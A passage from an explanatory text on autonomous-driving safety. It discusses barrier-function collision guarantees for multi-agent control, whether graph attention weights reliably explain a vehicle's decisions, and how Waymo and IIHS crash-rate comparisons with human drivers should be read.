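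$$\dot{h}(x) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 m/s and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

The hard part is finding a margin for which the car can always meet this condition. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the distance is still positive, but braking in a straight line can no longer prevent a collision. A valid barrier function must therefore account for braking limits as well as distance.

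Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, train a graph attention network to calculate a margin $h_i$ for each agent from its own state and those of its neighbours within a sensing radius. A second graph network chooses the agents' controls. The safety proof works as follows:

1. If every agent's $h_i$ is zero or above, no agents are colliding.
2. All agents start with $h_i$ at zero or above.
3. The agents' controls satisfy the barrier condition for every $h_i$. While an agent's neighbours stay the same, its $h_i$ therefore cannot fall below zero.
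4. A neighbour's effect on $h_i$ fades to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, so $h_i$ doesn't jump when a neighbour enters or leaves.
5. Steps 3 and 4 apply again after every change of neighbours, so no $h_i$ ever becomes negative and no collision occurs.

Each margin depends on a limited neighbourhood, so the same function can cover any number of agents. But the theorem applies only to a function that meets these conditions in every possible state, while training checks them only in sampled states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the trained network is difficult and may be impossible. They also observed that the attention weights faded towards the edge of the sensing radius, as step 4 requires, although training didn't enforce this.

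Step 3 causes another problem on real roads because an agent's margin depends on its neighbours' controls as well as its own. The policy meets the condition only if those neighbours follow the same policy, which a human driver in car B's position doesn't. The method also needs accurate observations and a sensing radius large enough for agents to react in time.

After training with 8 agents, more than 80% of the agents avoided collisions in simulations with over 1,000 agents. That is impressive generalisation, but if the theorem's guarantee had held for the trained network, all of them would have avoided collisions. The agents were drones and simplified vehicles, and the simulations didn't include roads or traffic rules. In a physical test, six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, but that is too few trials to rule out a collision rate of about 9% per trial.

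Xu and colleagues propose a filter that calculates its barrier instead of learning it, which avoids relying on an unverified neural network. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and it uses the smallest margin during that manoeuvre as the barrier. If that braking plan is safe now, the rest of it will still be available at the next step, so the filter always has at least one safe option.

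In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented all collisions. On a roundabout where recordings covered 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 kilometres, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. Zero collisions over that distance would still be consistent with a rate of one every 38 kilometres, so the main evidence for safety is the proof. The proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and start in a state where a collision is avoidable. It also assumes that all of them cooperate and share their states and routes without delay, which isn't true of ordinary traffic. Neither method protects against a vehicle missing from its input.

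### Whether edges and weights explain a decision

An engineer who wants to know why the ego vehicle stayed on the ramp could look at the graph's edges or the attention weights. The network used them in its calculation, so they seem like a natural explanation. *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2023) cites PlanT, a transformer planner whose attention weights could identify the most relevant road user even when it wasn't the closest.

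*Toward Heterogeneous Graph-based Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Simulation* (Tabatabaie, He and colleagues, 2025) presents HGIL, a model that uses separate graphs for nearby vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. One set of weights shows how much each group matters, and another shows how much individual nodes matter. An engineer could first see that pedestrians affected a decision and then find out which pedestrian did.

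Tabatabaie and colleagues tested HGIL's explanations on Argoverse 2 by removing nodes with an attention weight above 0.7. This changed the final displacement error (FDE) by 58% on average for the group-level weights and 44% for the node-level weights, against 39% and 32% for two other graph attention methods. The highlighted nodes therefore affect the output. However, the measure doesn't distinguish improvements from deteriorations, and the test doesn't show what happens after removing the same number of nodes with low weights. That comparison is important because deleting road users changed forecasts in tests by Roelofs and colleagues even when those road users were irrelevant. Tabatabaie and colleagues also count the small number of nodes above the threshold in HGIL's favour, although each receiving node can give at most one other node a weight above 0.7 because the weights add up to 1.

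Neumeier and colleagues tested GATv2 on an artificial task with a known answer. A central node had two neighbours, and the network had to find the more relevant one and calculate the difference between its value and the central node's. When relevance rose with that difference, GATv2 always gave the right neighbour the highest weight. When relevance rose and then fell, so that the answer depended on the central node's value, it did so only 49.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

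GATv2 can in principle rank neighbours differently for each receiver, but in small, sparse graphs the training signal for this ability often disappears. Changing the activation function and treating the central node separately raised the success rate to 98.2%. Even then, the size of a weight didn't reliably match the neighbour's importance, and Neumeier and colleagues conclude that attention weights can indicate relevance but don't reliably measure it. The task used one layer, one attention head and artificial data, so the failure rate in a full driving model may differ.

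Attention weights can mislead even when training has worked perfectly. In the worked example of graph attention, the ego vehicle gives A a weight of 0.79 in the second layer and has no edge to C. But the ego vehicle's final value of −2.24 comes entirely from C's braking, which reached A in the first layer. A display of the last layer's weights would highlight A and leave out C, the cause. A vehicle's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so a vehicle with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −4 contributes −0.4.

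A missing path in a graph is stronger evidence about a vehicle's influence than a high attention weight. If the network has two graph layers and a vehicle is three edges away from the ego vehicle, it can't have affected the ego vehicle's vector through the graph. Self-attention doesn't rule out any vehicle in this way, because softmax gives every vehicle some weight. Encoders with latent tokens are even harder to inspect. In DecisionPerceiver, which uses them, Contreras and colleagues accept attention maps that are harder to extract in exchange for better performance.

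Rerunning the scene with C holding its speed tests an explanation more directly. If the ego vehicle still waits on the ramp, C's braking wasn't necessary for that decision, regardless of C's attention weight. This test works for any encoder, but its results apply only to the scenes the engineer tries.

### Crash records from real fleets

Fleet data avoid the problem of unrealistic simulated drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

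Waymo took the human rates from police reports and mileage data, and adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also increased the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how well the cars merge onto motorways.

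The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), that result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two analyses count different kinds of crash over different distances, so their percentages needn't match.

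In Waymo's data, the difference between its cars and human drivers is among the largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Its cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. Better modelling of interactions may have contributed, but the crash record doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the encoder rather than the sensors, cautious driving rules and the absence of tired or drunk drivers.

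To isolate the encoder's effect, a company would have to run two encoders in otherwise identical cars on the same roads. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, the cars with each encoder would have to drive about 2.3 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in that rate. That is more than eight times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.
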